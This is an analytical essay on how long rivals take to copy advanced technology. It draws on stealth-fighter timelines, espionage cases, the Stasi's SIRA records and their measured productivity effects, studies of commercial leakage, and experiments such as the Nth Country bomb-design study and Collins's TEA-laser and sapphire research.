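Lockheed began flying two small demonstrators, called Have Blue, in 1977. It won the contract for the full-size F-117 in November 1978, flew the first one 31 months later and had the aircraft in service by October 1983. It worked fast partly because it invented little beyond the stealth design. The engines came from one American fighter, the flight-control computers from another, and the navigation system from the B-52 bomber. A rival without such proven parts would have to develop them too.

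Westwick writes that Soviet analysts knew of the programme by 1975 from reading the American trade press. On 22 August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that "we have demonstrated to our satisfaction that the technology works" (*Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Critics accused him of electioneering, and he replied that denial was no longer possible. The United States kept the F-117 itself secret even from Britain until late 1985, and from the public until November 1988. In the Gulf War of 1991, F-117s made up 2.5% of the attacking force but hit 31% of the first day's targets, and Iraq shot none of them down.

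In March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an American F-117 near Belgrade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001) blames predictable routes, spies who watched aircraft leave their Italian base, and the opening of the bomb-bay doors, which disrupted the aircraft's radar-evading shape. Russia and China both studied the wreckage. General John Jumper of the US Air Force said it would be "very, very hard to duplicate" the aircraft from the pieces. He had good reason to play down the loss, but he was probably right, because the fragments showed neither the complete shape nor how Lockheed had made them. Some of the radar-absorbent materials changed their properties with temperature and humidity, and ground crews at first had to smooth over gaps by hand with a special putty. A copy would also have been out of date, because the F-117's flat facets were a product of 1970s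 computing and newer American designs had already replaced them with curves.

### Twelve years or forty

China began work on its J-20 fighter in the late 1990s and officially put it into service in autumn 2017, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). The J-20 first flew in January 2011. Russia started on the aircraft that became the Su-57 in 2002 and first flew it in January 2010. Its air force received the first production aircraft in December 2020.

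| Clock | Counted from | Counted to | J-20 | Su-57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Have Blue flies, 1977 | First flight | 33 years | 32 years |
| Success | F-117 enters service, October 1983 | Service | 34 years | 37 years |
| Success | F-22 enters service, 2005 | Service | 12 years | 15 years |
| News | Harold Brown's statement, August 1980 | Service | 37 years | 40 years |
| News | F-117 made public, November 1988 | Service | 29 years | 32 years |
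| News | Gulf War, January 1991 | Service | 27 years | 30 years |
| Commitment | Follower starts work | Service | About 20 years | 18 years |

The shortest lags are measured from 2005, when the F-22, an American stealth fighter built for air combat, entered service. The F-22 is used for comparison because the J-20 and Su-57 have similar roles. But the United States had already operated stealth aircraft for 22 years by then, so measuring from 2005 leaves out most of its lead. It was the only country with stealth combat aircraft in service for 34 years.

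If copying stealth aircraft means matching the American ones, it is not yet clear how long rivals will take. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in several respects, and in The Diplomat they noted that nobody else had fielded a bomber like the American B-2. Even the old F-117 could attack ground targets, which the J-20 could not yet do, though the J-20 was more manoeuvrable. By 2026 China had hundreds of J-20s, but upgraded ones were still appearing without the engine intended for them. Russia had far fewer Su-57s, and analysts disagree about how stealthy they are.

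Most surprisingly, once they had committed to a programme, both followers took about as long as the United States did with the F-22, which became operational roughly twenty years after its programme began.

### Alan Brown's theory of secrecy

Alan Brown, the engineer quoted earlier on hiding that a problem has been solved, was Lockheed's first F-117 programme manager. In the early 1970s most people thought the fourth-root rule made work on stealth pointless, and he doubted that anyone would "put resources into a problem that can't be solved within a generation". He had good reason, since small improvements barely shorten a radar's range, so an outsider who made some progress would see little benefit and might well stop.

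But secrecy of this kind can explain only a small part of the lag. Harold Brown publicly revealed that stealth worked less than three years after Have Blue first flew, and China put the J-20 into service 37 years after his announcement. Even counting from the F-117's public unveiling in 1988 or its bombing of Baghdad in 1991, the lag was more than 25 years.

The United States did keep stealth's performance secret for longer. Westwick reports that published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square metres. By the fourth-root rule, that is a 47-fold difference in detection range, so a radar that could detect the aircraft at 200 km if the highest estimate were right could detect it only at about 4 km if the lowest were. Anyone who believed the highest estimate had little reason to copy the aircraft. Brow quotes the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, who thought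 other countries would have pushed much harder if they had known what cross-sections the Americans were achieving.

Soviet military theorists, however, seem to have taken stealth very seriously. They treated it, together with precision weapons, as part of a revolution in warfare, and American analysts learned some of its implications from reading them. The Soviet Union had heard about stealth and apparently believed what it heard, but still built no comparable aircraft. This fits the four-route search, in which news of a technology can persuade a follower to start, but the follower must still develop it. With stealth, though, the news didn't even lead to a prompt start. The Gulf War changed Chinese thinking about air power, yet China began the J-20 programme only some years later.

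Secrecy also added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 and put a barrier between Northrop's designers and the workers building the aircraft.

### Gowadia and Su Bin

American courts have convicted two men of crimes involving China and stealth technology. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2's propulsion at Northrop, helped China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. A jury convicted him in 2010, and he was sentenced to 32 years in prison in 2011. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to steal data on the F-22, the F-35 and an American transport aircraft. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

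Neither conviction shows what the J-20's designers gained. The nozzle was for a missile, and Su's scheme ran from 2008 to 2014, starting about a decade after the J-20 programme and ending three years after the aircraft's first flight. Files arriving that late could have helped with testing, electronics and production, but probably not much with the basic shape.

Other evidence is circumstantial. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* notes that China surprised aviation experts by developing such an advanced aircraft so quickly, and finds suggestive but inconclusive signs of stolen technology. James Anderson, a former acting under secretary of defense, believes espionage saved China time and resources on the J-20, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*.

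Gilli and Gilli try to measure how much China gained from stolen designs. They estimate that hackers took some fifty terabytes from Pentagon servers in three intrusions between 2007 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. Yet a Chinese J-20 cost perhaps $100 million to $120 million, against about $143 million for an American F-22. They call that a saving of 14 to 20%, though their own figures give 16 to 30%. The price of one aircraft is a poor measure of the gain, because stolen designs should save money mainly on research and development, and because lower Chinese wages also reduce the price.

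They also argue that China saved little time, since both fighters took about twenty years to develop. But by their own account, China's experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. If a country starting that far behind matched the American timetable, something probably helped it a good deal. Theft may have helped, but so may the Russian fighters China bought, the foreign experts it hired and its advance knowledge of what kind of aircraft it was aiming for.

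### Why stolen files might save less than they once did

Gilli and Gilli argue more broadly that growing complexity has made weapons harder to copy, despite cyber espionage and global trade. A follower gains by copying only if it can turn foreign designs into a working weapon without first building a new industry, and if it gets the leader's know-how quickly. They think both conditions held around 1900 and have since weakened.

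One explanation for why stealth aircraft are hard to copy is that so many of their parts can interfere with each other. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000. 500 parts form about 125,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts form 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines in a 1958 fighter to 1.7 million in the F-22. Small faults also matter more. Three screws protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low radar echo.

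This complexity makes it harder to use what spies obtain. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, could develop a reliable aircraft engine within a year because the same tools and skills served both. Later weapons needed machines that ordinary industry didn't have. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

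The know-how is also harder to steal, because it consists largely of tacit knowledge spread over many people. Fuchs alone could describe much of an atomic bomb, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a fraction of what they knew. Mauro Gilli told Gady in an interview for The Diplomat that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out production steps or contain instructions that outsiders can't understand. Even the original maker can lose the know-how. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

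Westwick also thinks manufacturing is the main obstacle to copying stealth. He cites Kelly Johnson's claim that the Soviets couldn't have built the SR-71, a very fast American spy plane, even from the blueprints, because they couldn't work titanium well enough. That may be true, but Groves said the same about the atomic bomb a year before the Soviet Union tested one. People who have built something difficult may overestimate how much others need their experience.

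### Dreadnoughts and the J-20

The main evidence for the complexity argument is a comparison with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 whose speed and heavy guns made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines and opposed larger ships because he could lose political support over them. German yards had known of the British idea since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905.

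Gilli and Gilli nevertheless find that Germany caught up with Britain in three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were making good turbines, some without foreign partners. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones. China had far more stolen information, foreign investment and time than Germany, but after twenty years its fighter was still inferior to the F-22.

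The two cases differed in more than complexity. Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial countries. Six inches of Krupp's armour was about as good as eight inches of the British plate it was compared with, and the German chemical industry supplied better propellants. China in the 1990s had no such advantages in aviation, and a follower that far behind might be slow to copy even a much simpler machine. Gilli and Gilli also seem to judge China more strictly. They mention only in passing that German warships had disadvantages that affected their mobility, but they treat the J-20's weak engines as one of its main failings.

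Japan provides a better test because in the 1980s and 1990s it led the world in many technologies and had worked with American arms makers for decades. It based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16, but the result was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. Gilli and Gilli also point out that the US Air Force would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production only six years after stopping it. These cases, and the fact that the AL-31 took much longer to copy than the Nene, make it likely that complexity slows copying, but they don't show how much of China's delay it caused.

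### The critics

In *Correspondence* (2019), Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh respond to the article, and Gilli and Gilli reply. Horowitz's theory emphasises money and organisational change. Gilli and Gilli quote him as saying that copying specific technologies isn't difficult, and that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology easier to "loot". On his theory, a rich and determined state should be able to copy the hardware fairly quickly, but Gilli and Gilli expect even that state to need years of trial and error.

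Mauro Gilli told Gady that the most common objection from political scientists was that a country can build what it really wants to. He answered that determination doesn't speed up some kinds of learning, and cited the many years and billions of dollars China had spent on its jet engines. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but led everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little when a small flaw lets an enemy see the aircraft first.

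Chinese aircraft since 2019 have weakened some of the evidence in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet". The paper emphasized that three of the four J-20s at a November 2018 air show flew with Russian engines, but a version with Chinese engines debuted publicly in 2021. China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in 2024, and launched a naval version from an aircraft carrier by catapult in 2025. In December 2024, two tailless Chinese aircraft were seen flying, and they were unlike anything the United States had shown in public. China would be unlikely to be testing new designs of its own if it could only copy slowly.

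However, Gilli and Gilli argued only that China couldn't catch up cheaply and quickly, not that it would fail, and these aircraft appeared more than two decades after China began the J-20. Photographs also can't show an aircraft's radar cross-section, the quality of its software or how often it breaks down. China's progress since 2019 is therefore good evidence against a permanent American lead, but weaker evidence about whether copying was easy.

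### Rivals that built something else

A follower may lag for a long time because it chose other priorities, not because it tried and failed. Brow thinks the Soviet Union could have built stealth aircraft but preferred to improve its air defences. He supports this with an index of national power on which the Soviet Union scored 0.16 to 0.17 in the 1980s, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for the United States. But the index measures soldiers, military spending, steel and iron, energy and population, while stealth depended heavily on computers and specialised radar research, so the index can't show that the Soviet Union was able to build such an aircraft.

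The Soviet preference for air defence is easier to establish, since it was long-standing policy. The American defence secretary Caspar Weinberger said in 1987 that the threat from American bombers had already forced Moscow to spend the equivalent of over $120 billion on air defence. In 1984 American intelligence judged that any Soviet stealth programme was probably at a very early stage. It thought an aircraft unlikely before the 1990s, and by then the Soviet Union was collapsing.

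Lack of money best explains Russia's delay after 1991. Its score on the same index had fallen to 0.03 by 2007. Russia still started the Su-57 programme in 2002, so it wanted a stealth aircraft by then, and the slow progress since probably reflects both tight budgets and technical difficulty. American allies such as Britain and Japan had less need to develop stealth fighters because they could buy the F-35.

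The J-20 is the best evidence of how long a determined follower needs, because China had the money and wanted the aircraft. Brow thinks, though, that China gave higher priority to keeping American forces at a distance with missiles and air defences. Gady suggested that such weapons were better value than expensive aircraft and ships. Mauro Gilli replied that China was building aircraft and ships too, so it evidently didn't think missiles were enough.

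## Measured effects of industrial espionage and leakage

Case histories reveal little about what a follower gains from an average stolen secret, because historians write about spies like Klaus Fuchs rather than informants who handed over useless documents. To measure the usual return on theft, an economist would need a list of everything a spy service stole, including the worthless material, and East Germany left such a list.

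### The Stasi's list

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, ran informants in Western companies and universities and logged what they sent in a database called SIRA. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses SIRA to estimate how much the spying benefited East German industry.

The scientific and technical part of the database covers 189,725 items that arrived between 1968 and 1989. For each one, Stasi evaluators recorded the date, the source and a few keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". They then passed the material to the state firms and laboratories that might use it.

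In the working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) matched this material to industries by assigning as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 sectors, from leather goods to power supply. This placed 151,627 items in at least one sector. About 100,000 of them concerned computers and electronics, three times as many as chemicals, the next largest sector. Half of the 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer. The most prolific, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344.

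Firms could also request specific material from the Stasi. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, a large optics and electronics company, applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Stasi sources delivered relevant material in May, June and September 1988, so the theft alone took at least 18 months.

### What the spying was worth

Glitz and Meyersson measured the benefit in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Suppose an industry adds 10% to its equipment and 5% to its workforce. If equipment accounts for 40% of the value of output and labour for the other 60%, the additions should raise output by about

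0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%.

If output actually rises by 10%, the other 3% is growth in TFP. Better technology can cause it, but so can better management, mistakes in the statistics or fewer shortages.

Errors in the data are a real concern because East Germany's planned economy had no market prices. Glitz and Meyersson used a reconstruction of output and investment that draws on the statistical office's confidential internal papers. They lacked good figures for how output was divided between labour and equipment, so they used later figures from the ten countries that joined the European Union in 2004.

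Without East Germany's industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been an estimated 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a gain of about 15% in East German productivity relative to West Germany's. It puts the return from the spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

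If East German industry was, say, 33% as productive as West German industry after two decades of spying on this scale, it would have been 29% as productive without the spying. The 13.3% figure is therefore not the share of the gap that spying closed.

Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The gains were particularly large in sectors already close to the West German level. This fits the wartime history of the magnetron, which helped the well-equipped Americans far more than the Germans. It also means the Stasi put most of its effort into sectors where it could expect a poor return. In computers and electronics, a West German worker produced about seven times as much as an East German one on average, compared with about three times as much in machine building.

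### Cause or coincidence

East German output of microcomputers and polyester rose and fell with the number of stolen items of information about them. The American Economic Association takes this as a sign that the spying was useful. But firms ordered information about products they were planning to make, so output and thefts would have risen and fallen together even if the information had been useless.

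Glitz and Meyersson's main comparison is more careful. They tested whether a sector's gap with West Germany narrowed more in the three years after the Stasi received a lot of information about that sector, relative to its output. They allowed for permanent differences between sectors, events that affected all sectors in the same year, the size of the gap at the start, and each country's own research, measured by patent applications. According to the think tank ITIF (2022), the published result was that an increase of one standard deviation (a typical-sized variation) in the flow of information cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

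The Stasi might still have favoured industries that the government was about to modernise anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in spying unrelated to such plans. In one version, they relied only on informants already active at the start of the period, who could not have been recruited because of investment plans drawn up later. In another, they used the gaps left by informants who suddenly stopped reporting. Both versions gave larger effects than the main comparison. The second is open to doubt because they could not find out why the informants stopped, and the Stasi may have dropped some of them after losing interest in their industries.

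They also found that other developed countries, which never saw the material, did not appear to catch up with West Germany in the industries the Stasi spied on. Those countries would have appeared to catch up if the Stasi had simply been drawn to industries in which West German growth was about to slow.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only 16 sectors. Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix includes tests designed for such small numbers. For output per worker, a simpler measure than TFP, the main comparison would produce an effect this strong about 12% of the time even if spying had no effect. For the two versions based on informants, the figures are 35% and 19%. Economists usually look for 5% or less. Over one-year periods instead of three-year ones, spying even appeared to widen the gap in the version based on departing informants, though departures predict the flow of information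 poorly over so short a time. Leaving out computers and electronics cuts the main effect on output per worker by about a third.

The size of the estimate is also a little surprising. A simple average of the sector figures in the appendix implies that East German TFP grew by about 1.3% a year, or about 27% between 1970 and 1989. Taking 13.3% off the final level would leave growth of about 10%, so spying would account for more than half of the total. That is a large share, though possible for a country that an embargo cut off from most other sources of Western technology. The main comparison points the same way in almost every variation, so the spying probably did help, but the size of its effect is far less certain than the precision of the 13.3% figure suggests.

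Other countries might gain less from the same amount of theft. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists the planned economy, the embargo and the change in spying methods since the 1980s as reasons for caution. The embargo probably matters most. A country that can buy foreign machines, license designs and send students abroad has less need to steal.

### A chip that cost 566 marks

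The historian Jonathan Zatlin is much more critical of the Stasi's achievements. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electrical engineer who became one of the agency's best buyers of forbidden electronics. In 1985 Ronneberger wanted an American laser guidance system for aircraft. He had a West German businessman buy a plane equipped with one and fly it to East Germany, where Soviet specialists removed the system. The plane then went back to West Germany for resale.

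That year he also reached a deal with Toshiba, the first company to make 256-kilobit memory chips. East Germany was still struggling with 64-kilobit ones. For 25 million West German marks, Toshiba agreed to supply the equipment and know-how for making the new chips, and it proved very helpful. Then in 1987 the CIA revealed that Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for cutting quiet submarine propellers, which Soviet machines had been unable to make. Fearing a second scandal, Toshiba offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed all evidence of the chip deal. Ronneberger made copies of the chip templates so that East Germany could keep the originals, then broke up the copies and bathed them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched.

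East Germany had equipment, designs and instruction from the world leader. It could make the chips, but each cost more than 566 East German marks to produce. A similar chip sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 East German marks at the official exchange rate. The government offered the chips to its own factories for 17 marks to encourage them to use them. In all, it spent 14 billion West German marks on microelectronics and achieved little.

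The lags were also long. East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit microprocessors about four and a half years after West Germany and seven and a half years after their introduction in the United States. It used information stolen from Intel to produce a 32-bit processor, but only in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell.

Zatlin blames problems in manufacturing more than failures of espionage. Chipmaking needs extremely clean rooms, which East German firms had trouble building, and the shortages typical of a planned economy kept interrupting production. Making each generation of chips also required mastering the one before, so designs for a later generation were of limited use to a firm that could barely make the current one. Because of the embargo, Ronneberger also had to pay 30% to 80% above the market price for forbidden goods.

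Some of the effort was for show. In 1985 Ronneberger and a colleague were negotiating to buy 50,000 chips from a South Korean firm. The firm charged about half what the chips cost to make in East Germany and was willing to print an East German manufacturer's name on them. The colleague let slip to a foreigner that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo", and Ronneberger reported him for it.

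Zatlin's conclusion is based on one agent and the industry where East Germany failed most conspicuously, so it can't show what spying did for chemicals or machine building. It also doesn't flatly contradict Glitz and Meyersson, because an industry can benefit from stolen technology and still fall further behind. In computers and electronics, TFP rose by about 5% every three years in East Germany and about 8% in West Germany. The gap would probably have grown faster without the 100,000 stolen items.

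Stealing technology may also have weakened East Germany's ability to develop its own. In the 2017 version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson found that spying tended to displace the country's own research. That would save money on one generation of a product but leave fewer people able to design the next.

### What the victims lose

The damage to the victim is separate from the benefit to the thief. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known incidents of spying on American firms, most from 1995 onwards and 80% for China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending had both fallen by roughly 40%, and the effects lasted for up to a decade.

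Their best evidence that the thefts caused the decline is that firms that were targeted but lost nothing show no such decline. At Valspar, an American paint company, for example, a technical director downloaded trade secrets before leaving for a job with a competitor in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. The comparison isn't perfect, since a firm that catches a thief in time may be better run than one that doesn't.

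Export data show a similar pattern for whole industries, but with more uncertainty. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 40% over ten years. Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that Chinese firms' share of the world market rose to match, as it should have if they had simply taken over the business. World exports in those sectors fell by 10%. Chinese firms may have used what they stole to sell at home, which export figures don't capture. They may also have had the same trouble as East Germany in turning stolen designs into products that foreigners wanted to buy.

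Some of the thefts had little to do with technology. A manager at a Chinese plant owned by Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave Orbit's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut the company. A firm can lose a great deal this way even if no one copies its technology.

The losses were concentrated in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli infer that theft does the most harm where the key technologies are well established. A leader whose products change every two years loses less, because a thief who needs two years to use a design ends up with an old one. When Rolls-Royce sold the Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union, it expected the design to be outdated by the time the Soviets could copy it.

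### Leaks without spies

Most firms can find out what a competitor is doing without using spies. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much engineering know-how is too specialised for anyone to publish, so an engineer who needs it must either work it out or ask someone who knows. The people most likely to know often work for a rival that makes similar products.

The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) asked 100 American firms how quickly rivals learned about their new products and processes. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

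Even after learning how a product works, imitators need much of the innovator's time and money to make their own. An earlier study of 48 new products, published by Mansfield and two colleagues in 1981, found that on average imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Wiener thought that news of success alone put a scientist halfway to the answer. These firms usually had more than news, since they could buy the product and take it apart, but they still saved less than a third of the time.

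The two studies give a rough idea of how far commercial imitators lag behind the leader. Suppose the leader needs three years to get from a decision to a finished product. A rival that starts a year after the launch, when it knows the details, and takes 70% as long will finish 3.1 years behind the leader. A rival that starts when it hears of the decision, 18 months in, and works at the same speed will finish only seven months behind. The early starter would probably take longer, because it would have no product to examine for its first 18 months and could not be sure that the leader's project would succeed. But the example shows why a firm might guard its plans even more carefully than its designs.

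*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that firms usually take 3.3 years to cite another firm's science and 4.8 years to cite its technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's because a company may know about a result for years before it publicly builds on it. Technology may spread more slowly than science because firms publish much of their science but have strong reasons to keep their technology secret.

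Managers seem to understand that patents don't delay rivals for long. In the 1980s, senior research executives in more than a hundred American manufacturing industries rated patents as much less effective than a head start and the experience that comes with it. In electronics, patents raised the cost of imitation by only about 7% to 15%. By 1994, research managers in most American manufacturing industries relied most on secrecy and lead time, and least on patents.

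Secrecy can be useful even if the details leak within a year. If they leak after a year and a rival needs two more to catch up, secrecy has provided a third of the leader's three-year lead, and the leader can use all three years to improve the product and cut its cost. By the time the rival has matched the original, customers may be comparing its version with the leader's next one.

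## Experiments and field studies of re-creation

In the case histories, followers who learned of a rival's success usually had other help too. An experimenter can choose what to tell a follower, and a field researcher can watch what happens when a struggling laboratory gets help. Few people have done either. The best-known experiment concerned the atomic bomb.

### Three new physicists and a library

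In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do it (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment because France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960 and American officials were worrying about which country would be next.

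David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified reports on the experiment, the physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including computing. They had to communicate in writing with the committee that monitored them, because a raised eyebrow might have told them whether an idea was right. In the four-route search described earlier, a good hint of this kind could save a year.

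Livermore expected the experiment to last one year, but it took almost three. The physicists completed a draft of their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the official account, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

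A government in a hurry might have had a design sooner. The physicists said they could have finished much earlier with a simpler kind of bomb, but they found the harder one more appealing and thought it had more potential. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the experiment, considered this a logical choice for a scientist but noted that a government might care more about quick results. On the other hand, these physicists were unusually good. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

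The physicists thought they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. The experiment can't show which mattered more, because Livermore had no second team that could read the same work but didn't know a bomb was possible.

### What stayed on paper

Because nobody built the bomb, the experiment tested whether outsiders could produce design information for themselves, but not whether they had the skill to make the parts or the industry to supply the material. It also relied on examiners who already knew how to make a working weapon. A real Nth country would have no such examiners, so it would have to trust its own calculations or test the weapon. The physicists were confident that their design didn't need a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen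 bomb without one.

An appendix to their report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. Running it for a year would take roughly a hundred times as much labour as designing the bomb. This fits the Soviet and British programmes, where the supply of material set the pace. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists physicists as only one requirement for a bomb, along with chemists, processing plants, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

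Frank rejected the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would expect "knowledge and understanding" to be much harder to pass on.

### The TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied that difficulty in the case of a laser that cost no more than about £2,000. In early 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory ran the first TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Many laboratories were trying to raise the pressure in their gas lasers to get more power, but nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere. The Canadians kept their success secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. Other laboratories then tried to build their own, and *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports on interviews with the scientists involved.

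The TEA laser is a good case for isolating tacit knowledge because a follower lacked little else. Any laser laboratory already had much of the equipment, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to judge, since the laser either worked or didn't. Yet Collins found nobody who had got one working from published papers alone. Every successful laboratory had been in contact with people who had built one, and talking to someone who knew about the laser only at second hand was not enough.

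Collins showed that published instructions can leave competent specialists unable to repeat something that an experienced builder finds routine. He didn't show that contact with such a builder was indispensable. The Canadians built the first TEA laser with nobody to ask. Few laboratories that got stuck had any reason to persevere alone, because visiting a colleague was much easier than failing for another six months.

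The barrier didn't last long either, because by 1974 laboratories unable to build a TEA laser could buy one from two or three companies.

### Twenty years of Russian sapphire

Collins later studied a case with a much longer delay. A sapphire crystal rings when struck, and physicists measure how slowly the ringing dies away with a number called Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had been reporting Qs of up to 400 million. Several Western groups that wanted sapphire mirrors for detecting gravitational waves tried to repeat the measurement, but none got above about 50 million. At the crystals' frequency of around 40,000 vibrations a second, ringing with a Q of 400 million takes about 53 minutes to fade to a little over a third of its starting strength, compared with less than seven minutes for a Q of 50 million.

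Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. Others thought the Russians might have special crystals, perhaps developed for the military, and the Russians apparently did nothing to clear this up. The Western failures were weak evidence against the claim, because a badly hung crystal loses energy to its support and gives a falsely low reading. A follower could easily have concluded that the high values were impossible, as Soviet physicists had wrongly ruled out a reactor that ran on natural uranium.

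Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group from Glasgow University finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a piece of sapphire he had left behind. When they told him they had failed, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. They carried on because they had seen how he worked and trusted him. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and they spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week. In mid-June they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford, using American sapphire and without a Russian present.

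The visits gave the Glasgow physicists existence knowledge as well as skill, since they came home convinced that the Russian results were real. Collins argues that the surer scientists are of a result, the longer they will keep trying to repeat it. A physicist told him that nobody would believe a helium–neon laser could work without already knowing it, because starting one takes so much patience: "Once you know it will go you can do it." This is close to what Wiener meant by a change of attitude. Confidence kept the Glasgow group from giving up, but they still had to learn how to hang the crystal. They were convinced by the summer of 1998 and still needed most of another year and a second visit.

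The measurement was easier to copy than the twenty-year delay suggests. Collins attributes only some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, and the Cold War kept the two sides apart for much of that time. Western groups also probably had little reason to try hard until they needed better mirrors.

Much of what the visitors taught could, in principle, have been written down. Collins distinguishes five kinds of things that people learn by working together. Authors may leave a trick out of a paper to keep it secret or because the journal has no room. An expert may not think to mention a detail that a learner is getting wrong. Some things are much easier to show than to describe, and some habits matter without anyone realising it. People also have abilities they can't explain at all, such as speaking their own language correctly. Collins thinks that slightly more detailed published reports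 would make results easier to repeat. A spy or a departing employee could also pass on an unwritten trick as easily as a written one, if they knew it was important.

### Forgetting how to make a weapon

If weapon design depends on skills that people learn from one another, a country could lose those skills when its designers retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi used this argument to challenge the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published fifty years after Hiroshima alongside a longer academic paper. They thought much of the necessary knowledge lay in practice and judgement, which designers acquire over years as senior colleagues criticise their proposals. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of such tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament harder to reverse.

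The United States accidentally tested part of this claim when it had to relearn how to make the secret warhead material mentioned earlier, codenamed Fogbank. It had produced Fogbank in the 1980s, and The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* dates the decision to resume production to 2000. A government audit quoted by Fox News confirms that few records or experts were left by then. *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles* (Edwards, 2009) reports a cost of $69 million and a delay of at least a year to the warhead programme. Gilli and Gilli's figures, given earlier, are higher.

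The old process had left an impurity in the material that turned out to be crucial, and the new process removed it. The original workers seem not to have known that it mattered. Collins describes this kind of habit, in which people do the right thing without realising it. Better records might not have helped, since people don't write down steps they don't know they are taking. Even the retired experts might have been unable to explain the problem.

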